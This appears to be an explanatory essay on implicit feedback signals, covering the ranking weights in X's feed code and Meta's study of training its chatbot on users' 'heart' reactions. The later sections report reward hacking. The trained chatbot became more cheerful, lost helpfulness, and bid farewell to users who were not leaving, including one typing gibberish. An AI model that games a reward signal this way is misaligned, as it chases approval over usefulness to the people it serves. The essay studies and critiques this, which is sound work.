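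Shared weights can still allow for some differences between users. Someone who never copies links has a low predicted probability of copying for every post, so the link-copying term barely affects the order of her feed. The weights cause more trouble when one person acts differently on different kinds of posts. If a user often sends news articles to colleagues but only likes jokes, a joke with a 20% chance of a like scores 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. An article with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a copied link scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.225, so articles fill her feed even if she enjoys the jokes more. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with copied chatbot answers. Better predictions of her behaviour won't solve it, because the predictions in this example are already correct.

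Published code cannot show whether the weights lead to a better feed. X may have chosen them by judgement, A/B tests or fitting them to surveys, and the numbers would look the same in each case. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar point about the 2023 code's boost for paying subscribers' posts, which could have increased a post's reach less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had tested it.

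Outsiders can now check more of the system. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X let outside specialists review the August code before its release. X withheld the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers couldn't learn to evade them. X also plans regular updates, so the August weights may not last. Reviewers can confirm from the code that a like has a weight of 0.5, but they need some measure of what users wanted to decide whether it *should* have that weight.

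A feed designer could get such evidence by asking a sample of users how satisfied they were with their feeds, then fitting the weights so that the total predicts their answers. Parra and colleagues similarly fitted plays to star ratings. On MovieLens, Zhao and colleagues used the amount of each activity to predict satisfaction, and found a negative coefficient for views of further pages. A designer who assumed that more browsing is better would have given this activity a positive weight.

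Hand-set weights are not always worse than learned ones. In Maghakian and colleagues' image recommendation test, the hand-designed reward did about as well as the learned one, at least on clicks, likes and dislikes.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at Meta, describe in detail how they used a similar signal to train a language model. The signal was the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They call it implicit, as Guan and colleagues would, although recommender researchers would count it as explicit feedback.

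Han and colleagues chose hearts because these were common enough to train on, easy to interpret as positive, and associated with users coming back. People who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, after allowing for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. The association was slightly stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up ratings. The researchers admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", and they check its quality later by examining the models trained on it.

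The method works as follows:

1. Collect a million conversations, and label the last response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not.
2. Train a reward model, called P[Love], to predict the label from the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.
3. Have the chatbot write four responses to a prompt, score them, and train it towards the best one.
4. Repeat this with separate prompts and reward models for helpfulness and safety, so that the chatbot doesn't learn only to collect hearts.

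Only about 0.1% of responses received a heart, so the researchers added examples with hearts until they made up 10% of the training data. Every response without a heart still counted as a zero, even if the user had liked it. P[Love] fitted one mapping for all users, which could adapt to the conversation but had no input identifying the user.

Users give hearts to single responses rather than choosing between two responses to the same prompt. To test whether this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of human comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. But people had judged every response in that dataset, so a 0 always meant that somebody had preferred another response. The result therefore supports learning from single responses, but it doesn't justify treating a missing heart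 as a dislike.

Given one response that had received a heart and one that had not, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts when the company had tested that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would make P[Love] useful for predicting how many hearts a new version will get.

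None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. A signal that is a good guide to ordinary versions of a chatbot can become less reliable once training rewards whatever attracts it. Han and colleagues therefore trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], and gave each to randomly chosen users for at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
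|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases are relative to a very low rate. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,097 with the smaller weight and 1,280 with the larger. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. It should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many. The larger increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

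Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results show a 16% drop in the helpfulness score for the version with that gain. They more accurately call this a trade-off in their conclusion about the live test. They consider the smaller weight a healthier balance because it lowered the helpfulness score by only about 4%.

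### How the chatbot earned its hearts

The trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The rate of heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Han and colleagues had found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a refusal a heart. They tried to filter these cases out of the training data, but this helped only a little, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

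The most visible side effect arose because people use hearts to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version with the larger weight learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it answered every message with a farewell. Both trained versions also ended their responses with a question about half as often as the baseline.

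This is an example of reward hacking, in which training increases the reward without achieving what the developers wanted. However, responses that say "bye" can explain only a small part of the increase. Their share rose by about two percentage points with the larger weight. If each of these responses became twice as likely to get a heart, the overall rate of hearts would rise by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. The warmer tone and other ways of closing a conversation probably account for more of the increase.

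It is harder to say whether the warmer tone was an improvement. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators do not represent ordinary users, which is why they wanted to train on hearts. The helpfulness score came from a reward model fitted to annotators' judgements, so on this view the drop in helpfulness might partly reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. But a user who asks for facts and gets cheerful, less helpful answers is worse off, even if other users give those answers many hearts. Han and colleagues do not report asking users in the live test which version they found more useful.

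### When more of the signal is not more satisfaction

The random assignment makes it reasonable to believe that training on P[Love] caused the increase in hearts. But the increase doesn't show that people liked the responses more, because hearts, like copies, depend on both whether people like a response and whether they act on it. Suppose people liked half of the original responses and gave hearts to 0.2% of those, which gives the observed rate of 0.1%. The new rate of 0.128% could mean that they now like 64% of responses and still give hearts to 0.2% of those. It could also mean that they still like half but give hearts to 0.256% of those, because people are more likely to answer a warm farewell with a heart. Even a perfect A/B test can't distinguish these explanations by counting hearts.

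Retention doesn't provide much support either. The association between giving hearts and returning came from comparing different people, and those who already enjoyed the chatbot may have been more likely to do both. Han and colleagues estimate that the odds of returning are 8% higher when the share of responses with hearts is ten percentage points higher. The live test raised that share by 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts did cause people to return, the odds would increase by only about 0.02%. They report no retention results from the live test, and name long-term satisfaction as a goal for future work.

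A company could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users in each group whether the last response had helped them, as the MovieLens researchers did with films. This would require some of the effort that implicit signals are supposed to save, but a sample could be enough to check a mapping applied to everyone. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. The chatbot would then gain nothing by saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but it could still do so at the end.

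Neither change would make the mapping personal. At an average rate of one heart per thousand responses, a user who receives ten responses a day would give a heart about once every hundred days. PReF needed about 20 choices to learn a new user's weights, so even if a heart were as informative as a choice between two responses, collecting enough of them would take more than five years. Some people give hearts far more often, and they have the most influence on a reward model that pools everybody's reactions. A user who wants short, plain answers and never gives hearts would get the more cheerful chatbot that everyone else gets, but could ask for plain answers with one sentence in a settings box.
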